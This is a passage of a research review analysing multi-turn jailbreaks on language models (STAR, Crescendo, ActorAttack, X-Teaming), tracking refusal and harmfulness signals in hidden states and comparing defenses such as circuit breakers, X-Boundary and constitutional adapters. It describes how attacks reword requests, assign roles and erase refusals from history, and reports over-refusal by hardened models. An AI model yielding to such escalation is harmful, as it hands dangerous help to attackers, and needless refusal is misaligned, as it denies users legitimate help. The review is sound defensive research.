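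Das and Fioretto's hardest test used mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. The test included 450 benign conversations and 450 attacks, which covered many kinds of harm, from hate speech to criminal advice. Velocity probes trained on these conversations were more than 80% accurate after three turns and peaked above 90%. The hidden states therefore contained information that separated the attacks from the benign conversations, even though no single message looked harmful. They did not compare the probes with a text-only classifier on this test, so some of that information may again have come from wording.

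## How the refusal signal changes as the attack proceeds

If the hidden states still contain a usable harmfulness signal late in an attack, the refusal signal may be what weakens. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a refusal direction turn by turn in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper compared its own attack, STAR, which combines role framing with accumulated conversation history, with ActorAttack and X-Teaming.

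### Refusal projections over three turns

Li and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to project hidden states from every layer onto the refusal direction. The projection for harmful requests sent directly peaked around layer 12 of 32. In STAR conversations it stayed low at every layer, and the gap between STAR and the other two attacks was widest around layer 12.

The turn-by-turn figures are for the final layer. The last two columns follow from them by subtraction:

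| Input | Projection | Fall from the previous reading | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.35 | – | – |
| STAR, turn 1 | 0.13 | 2.22 | 94% |
| STAR, turn 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 2% |
| STAR, turn 3 | −0.0081 | 0.0881 | 4% |

Li and colleagues attribute the steady decline to the model's own compliant replies, which they think gradually push its hidden states away from refusal. But they give no sample size or error range with these figures. The small changes after turn 1 may be noise, since three random readings would be in descending order one time in six.

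Li and colleagues call the layer-12 peak in the projection a safety bottleneck, but a peak doesn't show that the model decides to refuse at that layer. The peak may also come partly from the method. Arditi and colleagues take each model's refusal direction from a single layer, and a direction tends to separate harmful from harmless requests best near the layer it came from. If Li and colleagues took their direction from layer 12 or a nearby layer, a peak there would be unsurprising.

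The refusal signal also depends on the token at which it is measured. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that changed hidden states at different tokens and layers to find where a change would trigger a refusal. The effect was strongest in the middle of the input and weaker at the last token. A message can therefore have a low projection at its end and a stronger refusal signal earlier.

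The direction is also ambiguous, because Arditi and colleagues' method captures harmfulness as well as refusal. A fall from 2.35 to 0.13 could mean that the model's refusal representation has weakened while it still represents the request as harmful, or that it represents the request as less harmful. Li and colleagues don't report a separate measure of harmfulness that would distinguish the two.

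### Most of the fall comes at the first turn

After one turn, 94% of the projection's total fall has already happened. The conversation contains at most one exchange at that point, so accumulated history can explain little of the drop. But the request's wording and framing have changed to make it seem milder, and we'd expect that to lower the refusal reading in any model that reacts to wording.

Accumulated history could account for at most the remaining 6%, and possibly less, because the attacker's messages also change between turns 1 and 3. Li and colleagues describe the attack both as one large initial shift followed by small steps and as a progressive decline. The first description fits the figures better.

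*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal after persona in the model's processing. If that is right, a role introduced in the first message could weaken refusal before any history has built up, which is one possible reason for a sudden drop in the refusal signal.

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used the opposite design, keeping the request the same and adding history. They built a system that strengthens refusals only when a model's refusal score is above zero. They computed their refusal direction from harmful requests that the model refused and ones that it accepted. Both groups are harmful, so this direction should contain less of the harmfulness signal than Arditi and colleagues' direction.

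Kwon and colleagues preceded each harmful request in two standard collections with one harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with a positive score fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. It fell by six percentage points in one collection and by one in the other.

One harmless exchange therefore had little effect on the sign of the refusal score. The result doesn't show how far the scores fell, because a score that dropped from high to barely positive would still count as positive. A single harmless exchange is also a much weaker test than several turns of escalation. Still, the result gives no reason to think that merely having an earlier turn could produce a drop as large as the one in STAR.

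Li and colleagues could separate the effects of wording and history by also measuring the refusal projection for the direct request placed after the attack's earlier turns and for the attack's last message sent alone. Their tests on edited histories show that history affects whether STAR succeeds. If history has little effect on the refusal projection, it must influence the answer partly through something the projection doesn't measure.

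### Attacks can succeed while the projection stays positive

Li and colleagues report that the strongest ActorAttack and X-Teaming conversations kept "substantially positive" refusal projections. They interpret this as a sign that these attacks only partly weaken the refusal signal. Yet both attacks often succeed against the same model:

| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Success on HarmBench | Success on JailbreakBench | Refusal projection |
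|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 37.5% | Positive |
| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 85.5% | Positive |
| STAR | 89.0% | 94.0% | Near zero by turn 1 |

Attacks therefore seem able to succeed without a near-zero projection. X-Teaming is the clearer evidence for this because its success rate is high on both collections. ActorAttack's success rate is much lower on JailbreakBench, which would be consistent with a remaining refusal signal protecting the model.

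This comparison is limited because the success rates cover whole sets of attacks, while the projections come from the strongest conversations. Li and colleagues don't report a projection and an outcome for each conversation. A direct test would compare the projections of successful and failed attempts within one attack family. If the failed attempts had much higher projections, the signal would still help explain the outcome, even if the projections of successful attempts never reached zero.

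There is also no reason to treat zero as the point where refusal stops. The projection measures distance along a direction from the origin of the hidden-state space, and the origin has no special connection to compliance. In the earlier two-number example, harmless requests averaged 1.4, not zero.

Kwon and colleagues found that zero worked well as a cutoff for a different score, the cosine between the last input token's hidden state and the refusal direction, computed at each layer and averaged over all layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a cutoff of zero gave 89.5% accuracy, compared with 74.4% at −0.1 and 86.1% at 0.1. On Qwen2.5-7B, it gave 92.0%, compared with 44.1% at −0.1 and 83.9% at 0.1. Even with a cutoff of zero, the system missed about 24% of the cases it should have caught on Llama and 19% on Qwen. Because the scores differ, we can't use this result to choose a cutoff for Li and colleagues'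 final-layer projection.

Kwon and colleagues also tracked the cosine with the refusal direction as their system wrote answers to 200 harmful requests. It started at about 0.08 to 0.10 while the model was writing an opening refusal, crossed zero around the 25th token, and settled near −0.05 as the model moved on to safe alternatives. Their system was steering the model during this test, so an ordinary model may behave differently. But the negative readings came from answers that had already refused, which is another reason not to equate a reading below zero with harmful compliance.

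*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* suggests that a single projection may also be too narrow a measure. Adding the refusal direction during the answer restored at most 7% of refusals at layer 12 and none at layer 27, where the direction predicted the outcome best. The attack in that study set the first words of the reply, so the figures may not carry over to conversations. They do show that a direction can predict refusal fairly well while having almost no causal effect on it.

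### What the trajectory plots can show

Li and colleagues also plotted each attack's path in two dimensions, using final-layer hidden states. In their plot, STAR jumps from a "refusal region" to a "compliance region" in one step and then makes small moves inside it. ActorAttack and X-Teaming take shorter steps and keep returning toward the refusal region.

The plot uses t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding), which is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbors from the full space. It turns the distance between two points into a probability that they are neighbors, then arranges the points on the page to match those probabilities. The probability is close to zero whether two points are moderately or extremely far apart, so the method preserves long distances poorly.

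A hidden state plotted among the compliance examples probably resembles some of them in the full space, but the plot doesn't show what they have in common. It could just as easily be subject, style or role as willingness to answer. The length of a jump in the plot also doesn't reliably indicate how far the hidden state moved. The claim that STAR's first step is large and the other attacks' steps are short therefore needs support from distances measured in all 4,096 dimensions.

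STAR's opening jump isn't independent evidence either. All the paths start from the same state, so the jump seems to be the same change from direct request to attack message that lowers the projection from 2.35 to 0.13.

The regions also require careful interpretation. Li and colleagues cite Bullwinkel and colleagues for the practice of drawing them, but Bullwinkel and colleagues compared harmful answers with benign ones, and a region of benign answers differs from a region where the model complies.

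A better way to check for reversals is to calculate them in the full space. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which concerns reasoning over several turns and not jailbreaks, compares successive movements $v_t$ (the activation velocities of Das and Fioretto) by their cosine:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert \, \lVert v_{t-1} \rVert}$$

A $\kappa$ near 1 means the hidden state kept moving in the same direction, and a $\kappa$ near −1 means it turned back. For example, if the hidden state goes from (2, 1) to (6, 3) and then to (4, 2), it moves by (4, 2) and then by (−2, −1), so $\kappa$ is −1. If ActorAttack and X-Teaming oscillate, they should produce negative values more often than STAR does. Projecting each movement onto the refusal direction would show whether the reversals involve refusal or something else, such as a change of subject.

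### Readings for Crescendo and other attacks

Husieva and Alvarez measure the refusal signal in Crescendo attacks indirectly, through their outcome direction, which varied more across models and attack families than the harmfulness direction did. They suggest that attacks make harmfulness more consistent while "separately adjusting the refusal-related direction".

The second half of that claim goes beyond their evidence, since they don't report the average refusal projection at each turn. The greater variation could mean that the refusal signal takes a different form in each attack, or only that success and failure don't reliably indicate compliance and refusal. So their results can't confirm that Crescendo produces the kind of drop Li and colleagues found with STAR.

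In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied other multi-turn attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before each reply, they projected a layer-19 hidden state onto five directions associated with refusal. They combined these projections with 64 other features learned from the same hidden state, and trained a detector to predict whether the model was about to give a harmful answer.

On conversations generated with X-Teaming, the detector had an AUROC of 0.908 and raised its alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the first harmful answer. On conversations generated with ActorAttack's method, the figures were 0.915 and 1.06 turns. When Yan and colleagues removed the five refusal-related directions, the average warning time on the X-Teaming conversations fell to 0.33 turns and the false alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 15.5%.

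The refusal-related directions help a detector warn of an attack before the model complies. But the detector could be using a rise, a fall or a more complicated pattern, so its accuracy doesn't show that the refusal signal declines from turn to turn. The researchers could have checked this with data they already had, by averaging the projection on each direction at each turn, separately for attacks and ordinary conversations.

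### Why ordinary conversations are the missing comparison

Li and colleagues caution that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing also have low refusal projections. A detector that relied on low projections alone would therefore flag many harmless users. This also limits what the projection can explain, because a low value may only mean that the model represents the conversation as ordinary.

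Without a reading for ordinary conversations, it isn't even clear how large the first-turn fall is. The table below uses two invented averages for ordinary conversations and calculates how far STAR would have moved from the direct request toward each of them:

| Invented average for ordinary conversations | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 101% | 105% |
| −2 | 51% | 52% | 54% |

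The published figures are consistent with an average projection of either 0.1 or −2 for ordinary conversations. If the average is 0.1, STAR removed essentially all of the extra refusal signal with its first message. If it is −2, about half of the signal remained at turn 3, even though the projection was already below zero.

The baseline also needs to change with the conversation, since ordinary dialogues may drift too. If harmless conversations with similar roles and subjects went from 0.13 to −0.01 over three turns, the later decline in STAR would be an effect of conversation length rather than the attack. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) makes a similar comparison for long reasoning, attributing some jailbreaks to a refusal signal that weakens as Qwen3-14B's reasoning gets longer. For harmless instructions, the signal stayed largely the same across reasoning lengths from 1,000 to 47,000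 tokens, so length alone did not lower it. Dialogue differs enough from reasoning that this needs to be checked again for conversations.

Yan and colleagues built a closer comparison. For each attack, they had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the topic of the first message, with a similar number of turns, and rewrote any that their safety classifiers flagged. Their detector then counts only the risk above the level typical of harmless conversations:

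$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa_0)$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the detector's risk estimate at turn $t$, in log-odds, $\kappa_0$ is the average for harmless conversations, and $G_t$ is the running total, which starts at zero. If $\kappa_0$ is −2 and an attack's three turns have log-odds of −1, −0.5 and 0.5, the total rises to 1, then 2.5, then 5. The first two turns raise the total, even though each is estimated to be more likely safe than harmful, because their log-odds are above the harmless average.

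Matching the topic removes one easy way to tell the groups apart, but they still differ in writing style because GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations and a separate attack system produced the harmful ones. A test of STAR would also need harmless conversations with similar role framing, because creative writing often gives the model a character to play.

Li and colleagues propose to reduce false alarms by looking for both a falling refusal signal and a growing influence of the assigned role. They state that this combination doesn't occur in harmless conversations, but report no measurements from such conversations. The combination seems likely to occur in a long role-playing game where a character becomes more established with every turn and nobody asks for anything the model would refuse.

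## Which parts of the conversation shift the representation

By the last turn of an escalation attack, the model has processed the attacker's earlier messages, its own replies, the markers between turns and the final request. Any of these could change the harmfulness and refusal readings. To find out which do, researchers alter one part and keep the rest as close to the original as they can.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with their five Crescendo attacks. They applied their probes to the same fixed answers and plotted the results without listing the values:

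| Input before the final answer | What it changes | Share of tokens classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Nothing | Low |
| Earlier replies masked | The answer can't draw on the model's replies | Higher in some attacks, little changed in others |
| Conversation as one user message | Removes the turn markers | Almost the same as for the full conversation |
| Direct request only | Removes the history and states the goal openly | Clearly higher throughout |

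### The model's earlier replies

Crescendo's messages often refer back to the model's earlier replies, so the model's own words could make the final answer look harmless. To test this, Bullwinkel and colleagues masked those replies so that the final answer's tokens could not attend to them, and left the attacker's messages visible. In some attacks, including the one about an illegal drug, the harmful share rose. In others it changed much less, and they suspect that the attacker's messages matter more in those attacks.

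This fits their truncation test, in which restoring one earlier turn usually lowered the harmful share sharply. Masking the replies still leaves the model with all the attacker's earlier messages. Where masking made little difference, those messages were apparently enough to keep the reading low.

The replies might still have an effect in those attacks. A question and its reply usually share a subject, so either one could supply the context when the other is missing. Masking the attacker's earlier messages and keeping the replies would test this, but the study doesn't include that condition.

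The mask may also have let some information from the earlier replies reach the final answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it only as blocking the link between the two. If it blocked nothing else, the model's representations of the attacker's later messages could still have carried some of the replies' content to the final answer, and the test would underestimate the replies' effect.

### Turn boundaries

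Joining the conversation into one user message barely changed the readings. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this suggests that the models don't give their own messages more weight than the same words from a user.

The circuit-breaker model's behavior mostly agreed with this. It gave a harmful answer to four of the five joined conversations but refused the one about a firearm modification. If the firearm reading also stayed nearly the same, as their summary implies, then the model complied in one format and refused in the other with nearly the same reading. This is possible because the readings come from the fixed answer, not from the refusal.

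In Husieva and Alvarez's experiments, compressing the conversation into one message generally lowered the AUROC for separating harmful conversations from benign ones.

Both results could be right, because the change of format affects the two readings differently. In an ordinary conversation, Husieva and Alvarez measure harmfulness at the last token of a single message from the attacker. After compression, that token ends a long text containing every message and reply so far, so the latest request may have less influence on the token's hidden state. The final answer's tokens follow the same words in both formats, and the answer contains the harmful material.

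The choice of statistics could also explain the difference. Suppose harmfulness readings average 3 for attacks and 1 for benign conversations, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If compression leaves the attacks at 3 but raises the benign conversations to 2, the AUROC falls to 0.76. Bullwinkel and colleagues compressed only attacks, so they would find no change in this case. To distinguish these explanations, a study would have to compress both harmful and benign conversations and measure the request and the answer in each.

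### The latest message without its history

Removing the history also generally lowered AUROC in Husieva and Alvarez's experiments. The drop suggests that the hidden state at the end of the latest message contains information from earlier turns that helps identify an attack.

Some of that information may again be about the topic rather than harm. The full history would also have an advantage if the researchers built a direction from full conversations and then applied it to messages without their history.

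History can affect the request and the answer in opposite ways, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the truncation test, where removing the history made the final answer look *more* harmful. The last message of a Crescendo attack may contain nothing harmful, so the model needs the earlier turns to represent what the user wants. The answer contains the harmful material, so a probe can detect it without any history, and the earlier turns add a context in which the answer looks ordinary.

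### Depth alone

A long conversation might weaken a model's safeguards even if nothing in it is harmful. Husieva and Alvarez included the neutral-filler condition to separate this effect from the attack's, but they don't discuss its result separately. They base their published conclusions about history on the full, missing and compressed versions, so they don't establish how much the conversation's length contributes to the harmfulness reading.

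The evidence on refusal is also thin. Kwon and colleagues' test, in which refusal scores mostly stayed positive, added only one harmless exchange.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested much longer inputs, though with a single-message jailbreak rather than a dialogue. They gave Qwen3.5-4B a set of safety instructions, then a varying amount of text from Project Gutenberg e-books, and then the attack. The instructions protected the model less as the text got longer, and eventually the model did worse with them than without them on the same padded input. Defenses that changed the hidden state of every token continued to work.

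Lowet and Kurzeja had predicted this because a model's attention to its opening instructions weakens as the conversation gets longer. The same could happen in a long conversation with no escalation, and it might affect Husieva and Alvarez's experiments too, since their Llama and Qwen models received safety instructions at the start.

### The wording of the request

Replacing the history with the direct request both states the goal openly and removes the conversation. Removing the conversation was usually enough on its own to raise the harmful share. Comparing the direct request with the attack's last message sent alone would isolate the effect of wording, since neither has any history. Bullwinkel and colleagues plotted readings for both prompts but did not compare them.

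There is better evidence that wording affects behavior. Li and colleagues' STAR attack rewords the harmful request in milder terms and gives the model a professional role. They tested the attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the JailbreakBench goals, removing one component at a time. The success rate fell by 11.6 percentage points without the milder wording and by 17.8 points without the role.

### Changing the history but not the final request

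Li and colleagues also edited the history of STAR conversations and kept the final request the same. They call each earlier part of the role-play a scene. They report these results in a chart and describe them as follows:

| Edit to the history | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the scenes, averaged over three random orders | Substantially lower |
| Cut each scene to 30% or 50% of its length | Lower |
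| Keep only the last one or two scenes | Lower with two scenes than with one |
| Insert a refusal at the beginning, middle or end | Lower, especially when the refusal comes late |
| Replace the first scene with a firm refusal | Lower, and one of the strongest effects among the refusal edits |

Since the final request was identical, the history must have caused the differences. But lower compliance doesn't always mean the model refused, because the judge gives its top score only to an answer that fully meets the attacker's goal. A model that receives the scenes in the wrong order, or only half of each scene, may give a confused or incomplete answer without refusing.

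The effect of the inserted refusals is harder to explain this way, because they add text without removing any. But they also interrupt the story, so a harmless sentence inserted in the same places would be a useful control. The result of replacing the first scene with a refusal is less clear, because this also deletes the opening that sets up the role-play.

If a refusal in the history makes the next refusal more likely, attackers have a reason to remove it. Crescendo erases refused questions from the target's history. STAR replaces refusals with harmless text and retries when the model becomes less compliant. Disabling the retries left refusals in the history, and STAR's success rate fell by 19.7 points.

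The comparison between one scene and two doesn't fit the idea that each turn simply makes the model more compliant. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle scenes act as noise once the opening that gave them meaning is gone. If so, the order and function of the turns matter as well as their number.

Removing the accumulated history had the largest effect of any component tested, lowering the success rate by 25.5 points. The full attack succeeded on 94.0% of the JailbreakBench goals, so it still succeeded on roughly 70% without the history. Unlike in the edited conversations, the attacker's messages could also change when the history was removed. Still, much of STAR's success seems to come from its wording and role, which is consistent with the refusal projection falling mostly at the first turn.

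Li and colleagues conclude that history is an "active state operator" with a causal influence on safety. Their experiments support a causal effect on behavior but don't show that it works through the refusal direction, because Li and colleagues computed the projections in a separate analysis and report none for the edited conversations. If shuffling the scenes reduced compliance without changing the projection, something else in the hidden states would have to explain the effect.

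### Pressure that continues for dozens of turns

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed conversations for much longer than most attacks last. They tested three open models with one request for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the original goal. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

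They count each message as one step of depth, starting from the initial request at depth 0, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. For the shorter conversations, they generated two alternatives at every step and followed all of them to depth 11, which gives 2,048 complete paths, and repeated this with ten random seeds. Following every path to depth 101 would be impossible, so they sampled 2,500 longer conversations for each model and request.

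The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labeled safe:

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

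Salmani and Lewis also give a figure of roughly 45% at depth 11, but it comes from a single seed with Llama and the medical request. Across models and requests, the average ranged from 38% to 61%. In every row, between two thirds and three quarters of the total decline had happened by depth 11.

The harmfulness of the latest message doesn't seem to explain the decline in safe replies. Llama Guard also labeled the simulated user's messages, and the share labeled safe generally rose. After depth 30 to 40, that share stayed near or above half for most of the conversation, while the share of safe replies kept falling. If each reply depended only on how explicitly harmful the previous message was, the replies should have become safer too.

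Salmani and Lewis point out that a classifier can label a message safe even when it serves a harmful goal. Escalation attacks depend on such messages. The classifier's labels may also change with context, since an ambiguous reply can look more harmful after a long adversarial exchange.

The conversations continued after the model's first unsafe reply, so its earlier unsafe replies stayed in the history and may have led to more. Conversation length, the user's accumulated messages and the model's replies increased together, and Salmani and Lewis say that their experiment doesn't isolate any of them. Replacing each unsafe reply with a refusal before continuing could help separate them. If safety then no longer declined at the same depths, length alone could not explain the original decline.

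These conversations also differ from Crescendo because they begin with the harmful request instead of building up to it. Salmani and Lewis measured only replies and messages, so their results don't show whether the harmfulness or refusal signal changed.

### The missing causal test

The studies above change the conversation and measure either hidden states or behavior. To test whether the hidden state affects behavior, a researcher would have to keep the conversation fixed and change the hidden state. If an attack succeeds because a signal has weakened, restoring that signal should make the model refuse again.

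The test would start with an attack that succeeded and stop just before the model's harmful reply. The researcher would measure the projection of the hidden state $h$ onto a chosen direction, then raise it to $p^{*}$, its level for the same goal stated directly:

$$h' = h + (p^{*} - \hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

As in the erasure formula, $\hat{r}$ has length 1. For example, suppose $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state at the end of the attack is (4, 2), and the direct request has a projection of 6.4. The attack's projection is 4, so the edit adds 2.4 times the direction, which gives a new hidden state of (5.44, 3.92) with a projection of 6.4. The model would then write its reply as usual.

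The researcher would make this edit once along the harmfulness direction and once along the refusal direction, each at the token where that signal is clearest. If the attack works by hiding the harm from the model, restoring the harmfulness signal should make the model refuse. If it works by weakening the link between harmfulness and refusal, restoring the harmfulness signal should change little, but restoring the refusal signal should make the model refuse. Making the same edit at an earlier turn and then replaying the attacker's remaining messages would show whether restoring the signal once can stop the rest of the attack.

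Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding either the harmfulness or the refusal direction, so a large enough edit could cause a refusal regardless of why the attack succeeded. Raising the projection only to its measured level reduces this problem. The researcher should also make edits of the same size along random directions, and apply the real edit to harmless conversations of similar length. If those conversations also end in refusals, the edit has made the model refuse more in general.

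No study appears to have run this test on an escalation attack. Husieva and Alvarez recommend interventions of this kind as future work.

Lowet and Kurzeja added a refusal direction, computed with Arditi and colleagues' method, to the hidden state of every token while Crescendo and ActorAttack ran against the model. They compared this with their own defense, a small add-on trained on examples of an AI system following written principles. The add-on raised the share of attacks that failed by about 30 percentage points, more than three times the improvement from the refusal direction. The two defenses had performed about equally well against fixed single-message jailbreaks.

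This suggests that a weaker signal along one refusal direction doesn't fully explain why these attacks succeed. But Lowet and Kurzeja added a fixed amount rather than restoring the signal to a measured level, so that amount may have been too small at the turns that mattered. The attacker could also adapt its messages to the steered model's replies, and may have found a way around the defense.

Replaying a fixed conversation would prevent the attacker from adapting. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes case studies that replayed conversations this way, but with a different direction, which tracks how far a model has moved from its default assistant persona. In some of them, a user escalated slowly over a long conversation. When the researchers sent the same user messages again while limiting how far the hidden states could move along this direction, the model's replies became less harmful.

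An edit along one direction might fail even if the lost refusal signal is the cause. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that adding a single refusal direction had almost no effect, but adding the full difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusing and complying hidden states over the first half of the reply brought refusals back. Restoring the full state is therefore a useful second test, though it would reveal less about which signal mattered, because the full difference may contain much more than refusal.

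An edit to one token may not be enough either. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) used pairs of matched prompts, one that led the model to answer a two-choice question and one that led it to withhold the answer. Copying hidden states between them at one position could release an answer more easily than it could restore a refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) instead edits all the tokens that open the assistant's turn. It measures how a role-play prompt changes the signal at those tokens, then adds the difference back at one layer at a time and at several strengths. For an escalation attack, the conversation history would replace the role-play prompt.

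## How models that resist differ from models that yield

Researchers also study why escalation attacks work by comparing failed attacks with successful ones. They have compared different attempts on a single model, a model with a hardened version of itself, and several unrelated models.

### Successful and failed attempts on one model

Husieva and Alvarez derived their outcome direction by comparing successful and failed attacks on the same model. They graded the attacks with StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme for jailbreak answers. The outcome direction separated its two groups less well than the harmfulness direction did, and it varied more from layer to layer.

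The goal of the attack could explain some of the difference between the two groups, because success rates vary widely between goals. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 83.3% succeeded for a phishing goal and 23.5% for an illegal drug goal. With equal numbers of attempts at each, phishing would make up 78% of the successes but only 18% of the failures. The outcome direction would then point largely from drugs to phishing, and the goal alone would predict a conversation's outcome with an AUROC of 0.80.

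Husieva and Alvarez made 20 attempts at each goal, so they could reduce this problem by comparing successes and failures within each goal before averaging:

$$v_{\text{outcome}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\left(\bar{h}_{g,\text{success}} - \bar{h}_{g,\text{failure}}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the set of goals with at least one success and one failure, and each $\bar{h}$ is the mean hidden state for that goal and outcome. Conversation length needs a similar correction because an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds, while a failing one probably continues toward the ten-turn limit. Without it, the direction may partly reflect how late the final turn came.

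The outcome direction also can't show when the model began to yield, because each label covers a whole conversation. Crescendo's retries could show this, because a refused message and its accepted rewording follow the same history. Comparing the model's hidden states on the two messages would show what changed when it stopped refusing. Researchers would only have to save the refused messages, which the attack normally erases.

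### Circuit breakers against Crescendo

Bullwinkel and colleagues made 20 automated attempts at each of ten goals, on both the original Llama and its circuit-breaker version. Each attempt could use up to ten turns and ten retries. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original model and 54.2% on the circuit-breaker model. The 3.8% average for single-turn attacks came from different goals and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain the 50-point gap between 3.8% and 54.2%.

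| Category of goal | Original model | Circuit-breaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapon | 55.6% | 7.1% |
| Self-harm | 68.8% | 38.5% |
| Illegal drug | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| Phishing | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Firearm modification | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Biological weapon | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 100% | 94.4% |
| Incitement to violence | 76.5% | 72.2% |
| Murder | 37.5% | 23.1% |
| Payment fraud | 72.2% | 56.2% |

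With 20 attempts per goal, every success rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not. The percentages fit 111 successes in 173 attempts on the original model and 83 in 153 on the circuit-breaker model, so 27 and 47 attempts, respectively, seem to be missing. If all the missing attempts failed, the overall success rates would be 55.5% and 41.5%.

Even the direction of the overall effect is slightly uncertain. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 21 points for the ten-point reduction. The incendiary weapon goal also accounts for a large part of the reduction. Without that goal, the rates would be about 65% and 59%.

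In the hidden-state study, Bullwinkel and colleagues succeeded by hand on the incendiary weapon goal, for which only about one automated attempt in 14 worked on the circuit-breaker model. Their benign reading for this answer therefore describes an unusual success rather than a typical attempt.

### Adding conversations to the training data

Circuit breakers may fail against Crescendo because the method is unsuitable for conversations, or because its training examples were all single-turn. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with circuit breakers on single-turn examples, then added harmful multi-turn conversations. They also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, on four test collections. The last column averages those four rates:

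| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 62.0% | 8.2% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn examples | 63.0% | 30.0% | 12.4% |
| With multi-turn examples added | 15.5% | 12.0% | 31.0% |
| With near-harmful examples added | 15.5% | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| With a separation loss added (X-Boundary) | 17.5% | 16.0% | 11.9% |

Most of the improvement against ActorAttack came from the multi-turn examples. Those examples came from the paper that introduced ActorAttack, so they probably resemble the test attacks. Crescendo attacks also succeeded less often, which suggests that some of the protection transfers to other ways of escalating.

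But the retrained model refused far more harmless requests. Lu and colleagues attribute this to near-harmful requests, such as a question about a drug's effects on health, whose hidden states are close to those of harmful requests. Training that disrupts one group therefore also disrupts the other.

X-Boundary adds near-harmful questions with safe, helpful answers to the training data. It then adds a loss that pushes these examples away from the model's refusals to harmful requests:

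$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\cos\!\left(h_{\text{new}}(x_i^{r}),\, h_{\text{orig}}(x_i^{b})\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i^{r}$ is a refusal, $x_i^{b}$ is a near-harmful question with its safe answer, and $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{orig}}$ are hidden states from the model in training and the original model. Suppose the near-harmful example's original state is (4, 3) and the refusal's state is (3, 4), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. Moving the refusal's state to (−3, 4) lowers both the cosine similarity and the loss to zero.

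The separation loss uses refusals because Lu and colleagues expect the rest of the training to move most harmful examples toward them. Moving refusals away from near-harmful examples should therefore move the harmful examples away too. Another part of the training works against this separation by keeping refusals close to their original hidden states. The weight on the separation loss starts high and falls during training, while the weight on preserving the original states rises.

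On the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ActorAttack succeeded 58.5% of the time and Crescendo 34.0%. X-Boundary and circuit breakers with multi-turn examples each lowered these rates to 16.5% and 10.0%. Average over-refusal rose from 9.4% in the original model to 14.8% with X-Boundary and 34.8% with circuit breakers.

In these two models, the sharper boundary mainly helps the model answer harmless requests, while the multi-turn examples provide most of the resistance. Lu and colleagues support the claim of a sharper boundary with plots of harmful and near-harmful examples after training. They did not follow the hidden states through an attack, so their results don't show at which turn the hardened model begins to respond differently.

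### Resistance that doesn't rely on the refusal direction

Lowet and Kurzeja trained their add-on without using any attacks. They had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents illustrating the principles in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. A second collection of similar size illustrated a handbook on careful work, which contains no ethical values. They trained a small set of extra weights on each collection and subtracted one from the other:

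$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K$$

The matrices $B_C$ and $A_C$ come from the constitution documents, and $B_K$ and $A_K$ come from the handbook documents. The subtraction should remove what the two collections share, such as format and style. Lowet and Kurzeja call the result a constitutional adapter. They also built a version that changes hidden states instead of weights, by an amount that depends on the current state.

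The table gives the remaining attack success rates on Qwen3.5-4B, calculated from the reported changes. Rates for the trained additions are averages over three training runs.

| Defense | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| Refusal direction added at every token | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Handbook weights only | 98.0% | 89.4% |
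| Constitution weights only | 88.6% | 77.0% |
| Adapter that changes weights | 75.3% | 58.8% |
| Adapter that changes hidden states | 83.9% | 51.0% |

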